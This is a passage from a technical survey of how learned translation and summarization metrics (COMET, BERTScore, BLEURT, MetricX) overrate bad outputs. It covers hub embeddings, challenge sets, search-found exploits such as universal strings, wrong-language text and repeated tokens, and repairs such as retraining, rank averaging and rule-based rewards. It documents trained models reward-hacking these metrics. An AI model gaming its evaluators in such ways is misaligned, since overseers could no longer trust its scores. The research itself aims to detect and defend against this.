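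The idea is plausible because XLM-R was trained to predict hidden words from their context. "Green left the band in 1970" and "Green left the band in 1980" are equally good sentences, so this training probably does little to separate the two years. Amrhein and Sennrich did not measure the embeddings, but they point to earlier work in which pretrained models were surprisingly bad at filling in how many legs a bird has. That work shows that the models handle numbers poorly, but not that the embeddings are too similar.

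They also mention that human raters may have sometimes overlooked wrong numbers, in which case COMET would have learned not to penalize them. In the test on Greek translations, five sentence-embedding models with no training on translation ratings caught nearly all the wrong numbers, which also counts against a general failure of pretrained models.

A probe could show where COMET loses the number. Researchers would train a small classifier to tell whether two sentences contain the same number, first from XLM-R's embeddings of individual tokens and then from the single embedding COMET makes for each sentence. Failure on the token embeddings would support the hypothesis. If the classifier succeeded on the token embeddings but failed on the sentence embeddings, COMET would be losing the number when it merges the tokens. If it succeeded on both, the final layer would have the information but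 give it too little weight, and the ratings would be the more likely cause.

### One point close to everything

COMET's hub text is named after hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be the nearest neighbours of very many others. Suppose four unrelated sentences have the embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The cosine between any two is 0, but the vector (½, ½, ½, ½) has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so it is the nearest neighbour of all four even though it represents none of them.

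As the number of sentences grows, the middle vector gets further from each one, unless their embeddings have something in common. Suppose the embeddings share one component and are otherwise unrelated, so that every pair has a cosine of c. A hub made up only of the shared component then has a cosine of √c with every sentence. If c is 0.5, each sentence has a cosine of 0.5 with every other sentence and 0.71 with the hub, however many sentences there are. This takes many dimensions, because each sentence has to differ from the others in a separate direction.

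Hubs also occur in real text embeddings. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) found that some texts were neighbours of many others while most were neighbours of few or none. For one pretrained model, correcting this imbalance reduced hubness by about 75% and a classifier's error rate by about 9%. *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021) notes that search engines often return hubs for unrelated queries. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), researchers have found the same problem in speech recognition and recommendation.

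COMET's design makes it vulnerable in two ways. It merges each text into a single embedding, so no later step compares the output with the source word by word. Its final layer also learns how to score from training data instead of using a fixed measure of similarity. The outputs in that data were usually translations of the source, so the layer had few examples of how much to deduct for a mismatch.

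The vector that Deguchi and colleagues optimised without any text provides direct evidence about this final layer. When it replaced the output, scores on the English-to-German test set averaged 97.1 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 1.5, compared with 16.7 for a real translation system. The source and the reference therefore hardly affect the score when this vector is used.

It is less clear whether this is hubness in the usual sense. Deguchi and colleagues maximised the score, not closeness to the references, and they do not report how far the vector is from the references. It may lie in the middle of them, as a hub would, or far from the embedding of any real sentence, in a region where no rating constrained the final layer. Measuring those distances would settle the question. Scoring the plain average of the reference embeddings, where their search started, would also help.

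### Formulas that favour simple text

BARTScore did not learn from human ratings of translations, so its failures need another explanation. Yan and colleagues suggest that it gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. The score averages the logarithm of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and repetition makes the next token easy to predict. Suppose BART gives the first "Mallorca!" a probability of one in 10,000 and each repeat a probability of 95%. One "Mallorca!" then scores −9.2, but each repeat adds a logarithm of only −0.05, so twenty of them average −0.51. A correct translation whose tokens each have a probability of 50% scores −0.69, which is lower than the score for the repetition.

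Ease of generation cannot be the whole explanation. For translation into English, Yan and colleagues combined the probability of the output given the reference with the probability of the reference given the output. In the second, BART generates the reference, so an output gains nothing from being easy to generate. When they trained on the second alone, the translation model learned universal suffixes, probably because the reference is already likely once BART has read a correct translation, and extra words at the end barely change its probability. Computing the two probabilities separately for the "Mallorca!" outputs would show which one produced their high scores.

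BERTScore tends to give high scores even to bad outputs. It is based on cosine similarity, which can range from −1 to 1, but *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note that accompanies the software, reports that scores computed with the large RoBERTa model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. The software's release notes, as reproduced by the package tracker PyUp, add that good and bad examples get very similar scores, although BERTScore ranks them correctly.

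The floor helps explain how a full stop can score 0.892 as a summary, but not how it beats real summaries. The developers' solution makes this clear. They rescale the scores with a linear formula that subtracts a baseline b:

$$S' = \frac{S-b}{1-b}$$

With an illustrative baseline of 0.85, rescaling changes the full stop's score from 0.892 to 0.28 and the best summarizer's from 0.889 to 0.26. The new scores are easier to read, but the full stop still scores higher because the linear formula preserves their order.

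So the full stop's embedding must be unusually close to those of the references' words. It may be a hub, meaning that it is close to many other token embeddings. If unrelated words had a cosine of 0.8 with one another, a token whose embedding contained only their shared component would have a cosine of √0.8, or 0.89, with each of them. The full stop could be such a token because it appears after sentences of every kind. The special markers that RoBERTa adds at the beginning and end of every text may also raise the score. If BERTScore lets the reference's words match these markers, an output of one full stop has three embeddings to match instead of one.

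Mu and Lim did not test either idea. An easy test would be to score the full stop and other single tokens, such as a comma or "the", with and without the markers. If all of them score well only with the markers, the markers are responsible. If only the full stop scores well, hubness is more likely.

### Missing or misleading inputs

Some overrating happens because the metric lacks information. Many QE metrics receive the source and the output but not the name of the target language. A good Spanish translation of an English source deserves a high score if the user asked for Spanish and a very low one if the user asked for German. The metric's input is the same in both cases, so the metric cannot score both correctly, no matter how much data it was trained on.

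Knowles and colleagues took ten English texts that were supposed to be translated into German and compared a human German translation of each with a human Spanish one. COMET, which had a German reference, scored the German version at least as high for all ten texts, but CometKiwi did so for only four. MetricX-24 without a reference got all ten right. However, it was not given the target language, so it would presumably have scored the German versions higher even if the user had asked for Spanish.

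COMET may penalize a translation in the wrong language too little, even when a reference shows which language is expected. In the test by Zouhar and colleagues, Ukrainian translations submitted as Russian scored 0.797 and Chinese ones 0.536, compared with 0.853 for real Russian translations. Multilingual models such as XLM-R tend to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, and the scores suggest that the embeddings are most similar when the languages are closely related.

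One small model learned to write its translation twice. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may exploit the input format, with the second copy treated as a reference. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 on some inputs with a source and an output, some with an output and a reference, and some with all three. The training data also included artificial examples where the output matched the reference exactly and had a perfect score, and these could strengthen the effect.

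Liu and colleagues did not run a control experiment, and some evidence points against confusion about references. The doubled text in their example scored −2.91, while an output that matches its reference should score close to 0. They don't report the score for a single copy, so the second copy may not have helped. When Juraska and colleagues duplicated translations and scored them with a reference, MetricX-24 ranked the original above the duplicate 99.4% of the time. But those duplicates had only a space between the copies, while the small model put a line announcing a translation between them, which looks more like the label that introduces a reference. MetricX-24 also has a version trained only on inputs without references. If that version scores a doubled translation above a single one, confusion about references is not the cause.

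In MBR decoding, the references are unreliable because they are samples from the translation model. If a share p of the samples contains the same wrong year, a candidate with that year has a net penalty of (1 − 2p)d, as calculated earlier, where d is the metric's deduction for a mismatch. The penalty is negative when more than half the samples contain the error. If 70% do, the wrong candidate beats an equally well-worded correct one by 0.4d. A metric that is more sensitive to years has a larger d, which increases this advantage. The errors most likely to reach a majority are those the translation model makes consistently.

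Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET penalises a wrong number less when its references are samples. Their examples do not show how often MBR decoding picks a translation with an error that most samples share, because most of their samples had the right number. To measure this, researchers could group sentences by the share of samples that contain the same error, then compare the translations that MBR decoding picks with those that the same metric picks using human references.

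## Search compared with perturbations designed in advance

In the older way of testing a metric, researchers first choose a type of error, such as a wrong number, then insert it into a good translation and count how often the metric scores the original above the damaged copy. They call the inserted errors perturbations and a collection of such pairs a challenge set.

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, collected 36,476 examples of 68 types of error in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. A metric's result for one type of error is

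$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where C is the number of examples in which the metric scores the good translation higher and D is the number in which it does not. A metric that is always right gets 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) contains about 31,000 examples made from English machine translations of ten languages. Each example pairs a translation with a damaged copy containing exactly one of 35 changes, and people checked the pairs by hand. The table shows how often some metrics scored the original higher. Critical errors, such as a wrong number or an added negation, change the meaning, while minor errors, such as a repeated word, leave it clear.

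| Metric | All errors | Critical errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.7% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| chrF | 87.5% | 91.1% | 81.2% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| BLEURT | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| COMET | 94.8% | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| COMET-QE | 85.2% | 84.5% | 89.9% |

When researchers searched for bad texts, three of the learned metrics that look reliable here gave high scores to hotel reviews, full stops or wrong years. The only learned metric here that looks unreliable is COMET-QE, an early quality-estimation version of COMET.

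### Why COMET passed one test and failed the other

The WMT 2021 metrics task included a designed test called the corrupted-reference test. The organisers had two human English translations of each Chinese sentence. They used one as the reference and damaged a copy of the other, for example by swapping a number. A good metric should score the undamaged translation above the damaged copy. For swapped numbers, the version of COMET trained on MQM scores reached a τ of 0.993, which means it scored the correct translation higher in more than 99% of pairs.

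Amrhein and Sennrich used the same version of COMET for MBR decoding between German and English, and 16.6% of the numbers in the chosen translations were wrong. The two results come from different language pairs, and poor pseudo-references caused some of these errors. But both results could hold even without these differences, because in the corrupted-reference test nothing else about the translations can outweigh the error.

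Suppose that one of two translations contains an error, for which the metric deducts d. Let W be the advantage that the metric gives this translation for its wording alone. The translation with the error wins if W is larger than d. In the corrupted-reference test the two texts have the same wording, so W is zero and the correct one wins however small d is. In a pool of samples the wording differs. If W is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the translation with the error wins with probability

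$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Amrhein and Sennrich's measurements of the DA version of COMET give rough values for both quantities. Replacing one human translation with another changed the score by 0.111 on average, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.139. The table combines this σ with their average deductions.

| Error | Deduction d | Wins against its own original | Wins against a correct translation with other wording |
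|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged noun | 0.232 | 0% | 5% |
| Damaged name | 0.068 | 0% | 31% |
| Damaged number | 0.037 | 0% | 39% |
| One digit substituted, in German | 0.011 | 0% | 47% |

A metric that ignored the error would give 50% in the last column. The designed test would therefore give the same perfect result for nouns and for digits, although COMET can hardly distinguish a correct digit from a wrong one once the wording varies. Random samples probably differ from one another more than two professional translations do, which would push every figure closer to 50%. The share of wrong numbers in actual MBR output is much lower than 39% because most samples have the right number.

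Amrhein and colleagues considered the corrupted-reference test too simple for this reason and gave ACES three levels of difficulty for numbers and names. In one example, the reference names Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. At the easiest level, the incorrect translation is a copy of the good one with "Garza" in place of "Madonna". At the second level, the incorrect translation is the reference itself with the wrong name, and the good one is worded much like the reference. At the hardest level, the good translation is worded quite differently from the reference. The incorrect translation is then closer to the reference in wording, so the metric has to deduct more for the wrong name than it adds for the closer wording.

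A full stop's result under BERTScore also depends on the text it is compared with. In DEMETR, Karpinska and colleagues used a full stop in place of an empty output, which most metrics do not accept, and BERTScore gave the real translation a higher score every time. Mu and Lim, however, found that a full stop scores higher on average than the output of six summarizers. DEMETR compared the full stop with a checked translation of a single sentence, which is usually close to the reference. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so a real summary probably matches its reference less closely and is easier to outscore.

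### What each method can find

A designed test can only include errors that someone thought of, and nobody would have listed a German hotel review as a likely translation error. But ACES does include some of the failures that later searches ran into. It contains source sentences copied without translation, and predicted that these would fool QE metrics that compare embeddings. Four years later, *CAT-Translate* reported that MetricX-24 gives such copies its best score. ACES also contains translations into a neighbouring language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Text in the wrong language then became the most common failure when Liu and colleagues trained models against MetricX-24. Their search showed how readily a generator adopts this already known type of error.

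Designed tests have also found serious failures. COMET-QE scored the correct translation above an unrelated sentence only about half the time, as random guessing would. It also scored a translation higher without its final punctuation mark in 88% of pairs. In 47 of the 88 pairs in the corrupted-reference test, the MQM version of COMET scored the translation higher when a whole sentence was missing. BERTScore made this mistake in only four.

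Such differences between metrics support an argument in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025). The paper points out that a reward model's errors depend on the particular model, and concludes that the model's own scores should guide the search for them. A fixed list of perturbations has to be long to cover every metric's peculiarities, whereas a search moves towards whatever the metric being tested overrates.

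A search can't find an error that its generator never makes, and someone still has to notice the errors it does find. In the translations chosen with COMET, Amrhein and Sennrich also saw reversed meanings and nonsensical German compound words. They counted neither, so the study gives error rates only for numbers and names.

Sampling has the advantage of realism, because its outputs are the kind that users of a translation system receive. Designed errors vary more in realism. Some examples in ACES are genuine machine errors, such as a feathered dinosaur with "crumbs" instead of claws, and in many pairs even the better translation has mistakes, as it would in practice. Other examples are artificial, such as "ins production" for "mass production", which comes from replacing part of a word at random. Token-by-token search produces much less ordinary text. The string that fools COMET mixes several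 writing systems, and a metric's failure on it is weak evidence of how the metric scores normal translations.

### Comparable rates and worst cases

In a designed test, every metric scores the same pairs, so the results are directly comparable. *ACES* (2023), a later evaluation with the same challenge set, combines the results for ten broad categories of error into a weighted total between −29.1 and 29.1. BLEU was one of the worst metrics, and two metrics built on large language models, including GEMBA-MQM, also performed poorly. No metric was best in every category, and *ACES* advises against judging a metric by the total alone.

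The share of correct preferences doesn't show how much an error matters to the metric, so Karpinska and colleagues also measured the size of the deduction. Let h be the translation, h′ the copy with an error, and h₀ the full stop that stands for an empty output. The relative sensitivity is

$$z=\frac{M(x,h,r)-M(x,h',r)}{M(x,h,r)-M(x,h_0,r)}$$

If a metric gave the translation 0.80, the copy with a wrong number 0.78 and the full stop 0.30, z would be 0.04, meaning that the wrong number would lower the score 4% as much as having no translation at all.

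For the learned metrics in DEMETR, the deduction, measured as z, was between 0.004 and 0.07 for a wrong number and between 0.09 and 0.72 for a word repeated four times. BERTScore's z was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for a sentence without capital letters, so it penalised missing capitals more than seven times as heavily. Yet it scored the original higher in about 98% of all pairs, so counting preferences alone would have missed this weakness.

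The full stop is an imperfect baseline, however, because a metric that scores it too highly will have a small denominator and look sensitive to every perturbation. For shuffled or unrelated text, z reached 2.20 with some metrics, so such text lost more than twice as many points as the full stop did. Karpinska and colleagues describe the ratio as a rough estimate.

The success rate of a search depends on both the search method and the metric. After Chen and colleagues removed the gold judge from AdvEval, it rarely found replies that UniEval overrated, so a low rate can mean that the metric is robust or that the search was poor. Rates are easier to compare when several metrics are used to select from the same pool, as in the MBR experiments, but they still apply only to the translation model that generated the pool.

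A search can show that a bad text with a high score exists, and roughly how high the score can go. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) distinguishes between measuring how biased a judge is and studying what happens when an optimizer is attached to it. The two can give very different impressions, because an error too rare to change an average over a test set can still come to dominate a generator's outputs during training.

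### Checking that an output is bad

A designed test assumes that the damaged copy is worse than the original, which is not always true. ACES counts "male offspring" as an incorrect translation when the reference has "son", although it means the same. In its wrong-language pairs, the "incorrect" text is a human translation into Catalan and the "good" one is a machine translation into Spanish. Amrhein and colleagues expect QE metrics, which aren't given the intended language, to prefer the Catalan.

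With a search, nobody knows in advance which text will be worse, so someone has to check afterwards that the text it finds is bad. A universal string needs no further check, but a translation that says 1980 instead of 1970 is a plausible sentence, so the checker has to compare it with the source.

A script can detect some errors. Amrhein and Sennrich's number matching wrongly flagged about 3% of all numbers, which matters more when real errors are rare. With the MQM version of COMET, about 85% of the flagged numbers were real errors, compared with only about 59% with BLEU. If only 0.5% of the numbers had been wrong, six out of seven flags would have been false alarms.

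Amrhein and Sennrich manually checked only the numbers that the script had flagged, so their totals leave out anything it missed. One ACES example is a sentence about a man who spoke at congresses in Toronto in 1924, Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936. The incorrect version swaps Oslo and Zurich but contains the same years and cities, so a script that compares lists of numbers and names would accept it.

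Language identification is another check that takes little compute, and it would catch the Japanese text that a model wrote instead of Chinese. It is probably less reliable for short texts, for close relatives such as Catalan and Spanish, and for Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic, which share a script and much of their vocabulary. It can also wrongly flag words that should stay in the original language, such as the song title "The Toxic Waltz", which must remain in English for one German translation in ACES to be correct. Language identification also doesn't check whether a translation matches its source, so it would accept a hotel review in perfect German as a translation of an unrelated text.

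A second metric of a different kind can evaluate a whole text. chrF detected the string that fooled COMET, but it is less accurate on ordinary translations. In DEMETR, it failed to score the undamaged translation above the damaged one in one of eight pairs, and BLEU failed in one of five. A second metric that resembles the first is more accurate but may overrate the same outputs.

Language-model judges and people can assess errors that no script covers. But both can be wrong, and AdvEval's gold judge often disagreed with the students who checked it. When the difference is subtle, it takes many human ratings to tell a real failure from a disagreement about taste.

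### Searches for texts that are hard to translate

The same problems arise in searches for source texts that are hard to translate. Researchers want such texts because machine translation systems now do so well on standard tests, and in 2026 two groups at ETH Zurich produced them by optimisation. One group optimised texts against Sentinel, which predicts from a source text alone how well machines will translate it. The other used either Sentinel or COMET scores of actual translations. A text that seems hard to translate may be a useful test item or nonsense, just as a text with a high quality score may be good or overrated.

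In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) started from real English sentences and replaced tokens one at a time, using Sentinel's gradient to choose promising replacements and keeping 50 candidates at each step. Without a fluency constraint, the search produces texts that are hard to translate only because they make no sense.

The two-phase method applies a mild penalty for ungrammatical text from the start, but the first phase still turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". In the second phase, the program stopped optimising difficulty and replaced tokens to lower the perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. This produced "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

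A simpler version of the method only replaces whole words with other whole words and picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity. The table compares both versions with the original texts and with paraphrases by a language model. People rated texts from 1 to 5, and xCOMET scored translations from 0 to 1.

| Source text | Perplexity | Grammar (people) | Plausibility (people) | Translation quality (people) | Translation quality (xCOMET) |
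|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase | 62.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| Whole-word search | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| Two-phase search | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.82 |

The texts from the two-phase search are as fluent as the originals when measured by perplexity, but people found them the least grammatical of all the texts. People rated the whole-word versions higher, even though those had more than three times the perplexity. The second phase of the search had optimised perplexity, so it was no longer an independent check on fluency.

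Kalikman and colleagues recognised this problem in their work on text difficulty. They say that judging the texts by Sentinel, the score they had optimised, would be circular, so they used xCOMET, MetricX and human raters instead. The evidence from the human raters is fairly weak. The average rating of the translations fell from 3.8 to 3.4, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the raters saw versions of only 25 texts. For paraphrases, xCOMET fell by 0.05 but the human rating did not fall.

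Some of the lost quality may not be the translation system's fault. One altered text mentions a pump covered by "a lifetime manufacturer joist", and the Czech translation leaves out "joist". Kalikman and colleagues count this as a failure to translate an unexpected word. But no good Czech translation of the phrase exists, so it is hard to say what a better system should have done.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* trained its rewriting model with a reward that combined difficulty with grammar, length and similarity to the original meaning. The model came to repeat phrases heavily. After 3,500 training steps, the pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times, whereas the most frequent pair in the original texts occurred 29 times. The researchers therefore kept the more varied version from step 2,000, although most of the difficulty scores were still improving.

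The model trained on Sentinel lowered the Sentinel score from −1.56 to −2.01, which should mean much harder texts. But a second metric, COMET, rated translations of its rewrites slightly higher than translations of the originals, at 0.66 against 0.63. Training on the COMET scores of two translation systems lowered the COMET average to 0.48, and Sentinel also rated these rewrites as harder.

Ten native German speakers then rated translations of 50 of the texts into German, a language not used in training. On a scale from 1 to 100, translation quality fell from 56.5 for the originals to 41.3 for the rewrites. This is better evidence that the rewrites are really harder to translate than the other group obtained. The automatic judge had wrongly scored the rewrites as more natural than the originals, at 87 against 82, while the human raters scored them as less natural, at 60 against 67. The judge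 was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that the researchers had trained to write the rewrites.

### From a found error to a measured one

Search and designed tests work well in sequence. Amrhein and Sennrich noticed wrong years and names in translations chosen with COMET, then made controlled edits to measure how much each type of error lowered the score. ACES reused those edits and extended them to 42 language pairs. A weakness found in one metric and one language pair thus led to a test that can be applied to any metric, and it was applied to metrics entered at WMT 2022.

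Programs can now do part of this work for language-model judges and reward models. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a way to discover a judge's biases automatically. Its list for the judge Qwen3-8B includes preferences for more information, for answers with explanations, and for educational detail. These overlap so much that adding an explanation to an answer might trigger all three. To measure such biases separately, someone first has to merge the duplicates or define how they differ.

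*RewardExplainer* (2026) was left with six biases after filtering and merging. The researchers then took pairs of answers in which one was already known to be better, and had GPT-4o minimally rewrite the worse answer to show one of the biases while keeping its meaning and quality. They discarded rewrites that lacked the bias or had become too good. This gave them a designed test for an error that a program had found. The rewritten answer is still the worse one, so a reward model that prefers it has made a mistake, and no one has to judge each pair from scratch.

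## Repairing the metric or constraining the search

Once a search has found a text that fools a metric, developers can add it to the metric's training data. They can also leave the metric unchanged and combine it with others, add rules to the reward, or correct the scores afterwards. Searching again after repairing a metric is a better test than checking that it catches the original error, because the new search may find a different one. Only some researchers searched again.

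### Retraining COMET on damaged translations

Amrhein and Sennrich thought that COMET might tolerate wrong numbers and names because its training data contained too few such errors. They took the machine translations between German and English in WMT's ratings from 2017 to 2019 and copied each one that contained a number or a name, adding one random error, such as a changed digit or a missing letter. Each copy got the original's human score minus a fixed penalty. This added about 61,000 artificial examples to about 640,000 real ones, and adding more did not help.

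They trained three versions, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. The smallest penalty made little difference. With the largest, several kinds of damage to a number or name lowered the score more than the same damage to an ordinary noun. Substituting a digit still did not, even though the deduction in the training data was about twenty times the 0.037 that the original model deducted on average for a wrong number. All three versions ranked translation systems about as well as the original did.

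Amrhein and Sennrich then repeated MBR decoding with the version that had the largest penalty. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the numbers and names in the chosen translations.

| Utility metric | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (DA), original | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET (DA), retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
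| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |

Retraining helped in every column, most of all with names in German. The retrained COMET beat one of the two lexical metrics in two columns but never beat both. The second search counted only numbers and names, so it could not have revealed a new weakness. The new training examples also did not cover the reversed meanings and nonsensical compounds that the first search found.

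### Retraining the reward model in turns with the translator

A metric retrained once learns from errors that a translation model has already made, but a model in training keeps changing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, ran into this problem when training the small language model Qwen2.5-7B to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. They first trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from the small model's, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. When they used it as a fixed reward, the reward kept rising, but according to GPT-4o, the translations improved at first and then got worse, and the small model added content that was not in the source.

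RIVAL therefore trains the two models in turns. In each round, the current translator produces new translations, and the reward model learns to score GPT-4o's versions above them. Some outputs from earlier rounds stay in the data so the reward model also trains on older errors. The reward model then stays unchanged while the translator trains against it with GRPO, so each round after the first is a new search against a repaired reward model.

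The table shows the results for subtitles. GPT-4o rated the translations, and the last row is for ordinary training on GPT-4o's translations.

| | GPT-4o's average rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| After round 1 | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| After round 2 | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| After round 3 | 3.53 | 66.5 |
| Ordinary training | 3.46 | 65.9 |

One update of the reward model clearly helped, but in the third round GPT-4o's rating fell while CometKiwi's score still rose. Li and colleagues suggest that a reward model that only learns which of two translations is better leaves the translator too much freedom. They added a second output to the reward model to predict a translation's BLEU score, and tested it on WMT data. With this output, English-to-Chinese BLEU rose from 34.8 after the first round to 39.4 after the third, whereas without it BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1. CometKiwi's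 score rose in both cases.

The subtitle ratings may be too favourable because GPT-4o both supplied the translations to imitate and judged the results. It gave its own translations an average of 4.00, so a model might have gained points merely by sounding like GPT-4o. The repair was also limited to the languages used in training. After three rounds of training between English and Chinese with the BLEU prediction, the CometKiwi score for English to German fell from 71.5 to 68.7.

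### Combining metrics that make different mistakes

Kovacs and colleagues combined the metrics without changing them. Each metric ranked the 128 samples for a sentence, and the program chose the sample with the best average rank.

Averaging ranks limits the damage one metric can do. Suppose one of ten metrics ranks a bad sample first and the other nine rank it 64th. Its average rank is 57.7, so it loses to a sample that all ten rank 20th, no matter how far the first metric overrates it. If the program averaged raw scores instead, one large enough error could decide the result.

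Human raters found no general gain from selecting outputs with a single metric, but they preferred outputs selected with a combination of metrics. The best combination averaged the ranks from all the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and several lexical metrics. Across the six language pairs, it was significantly better than greedy decoding (p < 0.001), and it was the best method for every pair except English to Hindi.

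Kovacs and colleagues also tried combining two closely related metrics, using MetricX-QE to pick 32 samples and MetricX to choose among them by MBR decoding. The table shows average error points per segment, so lower is better.

| Text | Greedy decoding | MetricX alone | MetricX-QE, then MetricX | Average rank, varied metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
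| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| English to German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

The varied combination beat greedy decoding on five of the seven kinds of text, and the MetricX pair on two. Single rows are noisy, and the two combinations also differ in method, but the pattern is what the arithmetic of averaging would suggest. If k metrics each have error variance σ² and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

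$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding metrics shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the resulting expected true quality of the sample chosen from the earlier made-up pool of 100 similar candidates, in which the greedy output is 0.50 better than the average sample.

| Metrics averaged | Unrelated errors | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
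| 2 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Two metrics with unrelated errors work at least as well as any number of metrics that share half their error variance. In this example, five metrics with unrelated errors comfortably beat greedy decoding, but no number of metrics with related errors does.

Yan and colleagues tried combining metrics in training, where the search is harder to resist. They went back to the English-to-German run in which BLEURT had produced the hotel review. One repair mixed the MRT loss with the likelihood loss, the ordinary training loss that rewards a model for making the human translation probable:

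$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

A model that outputs a hotel review for every sentence gives human translations almost no probability, so its likelihood loss is very large. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, training no longer collapsed, and the metrics trained on human ratings rose while BLEU and BERTScore stayed steady. MRT alone, stopped before it collapsed, raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE more but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

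Their other repair combined BLEURT with a second metric in the reward. Adding either BERTScore or COMET raised the entropy of the outputs from 6.58 bits to 11.55, the same as that of the human references, so the model had stopped repeating itself. Combining BLEURT with COMET also raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. That gain is weak evidence of better translations, because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE uses the same pretrained model as COMET.

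BERTScore worked as the second metric even though it is closely related to BLEURT. Both build on the pretrained model BERT, and their scores correlated at 0.82 even for translation out of English. But BERTScore's scores had dropped sharply when the model optimized for BLEURT began writing hotel reviews, so it did not share that error. A related metric can therefore block a known failure, but it protects less against undiscovered ones. Yan and colleagues did not have people rate the results or search for a text that fools both metrics at once. Mu and Lim's string of symbols and fragments, built to score well on three summarization metrics, shows that such a search can succeed.

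### Adding rules to the reward

Some bad outputs are easy to detect without a metric. When QE rewards led their models to write text of the wrong length or in the wrong language, He and colleagues detected these outputs with simple rules and subtracted a penalty from the reward. Translation quality then improved across their settings, and people preferred the results. The rules would not catch a fluent mistranslation of normal length.

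Liu and colleagues built a fuller set of checks after training with MetricX-24 alone had left their model writing mostly in the wrong language. Their reward for a translation y of a source x is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\[2pt] r_{\text{QE}}(x,y)+20\,r_{\text{WA}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here r_QE is the MetricX-24 score. A language-identification program checks whether y is in the requested language. If it isn't, the reward is the worst possible MetricX-24 score.

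The term r_WA measures word alignment, the matching of source words with the words that translate them. A multilingual embedding model links pairs of similar words. Precision is the share of translation words with a link, recall is the share of source words with a link, and r_WA is their F1 score. If a translation perfectly covers five words of a ten-word source, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, so the translation loses 6.7 of the 20 points. A translation that covers all ten words and adds ten invented ones loses the same amount.

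Each check solved one problem. The table shows results for LLaMAX3-8B trained with each version of the reward. The BLEU and xCOMET columns cover translation from the set of major languages. Liu and colleagues gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
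| MetricX-24 | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With the language check alone, the model went back to writing in the right languages, but its outputs were too long, averaging 79 tokens against 62 for the human references. Its BLEU score was lower than before training and its xCOMET score was higher, so a developer who looked only at xCOMET would have chosen this version over the one trained with the full reward.

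Word alignment fixed the length problem, but the model could then gain points by mixing languages, because words copied from the source align very well with it. The language-identification program often missed this. Liu and colleagues added a second program that finds passages in another language and hides them before the alignment score is computed. In the formula, y′ is the translation without those passages.

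The weight of 20 is a compromise. As Liu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 20, BLEU on their validation data rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while the MetricX-24 score got worse and xCOMET fell slightly overall. At 25, all three scores got worse. They used BLEU to choose the weight because training had optimized a learned metric.

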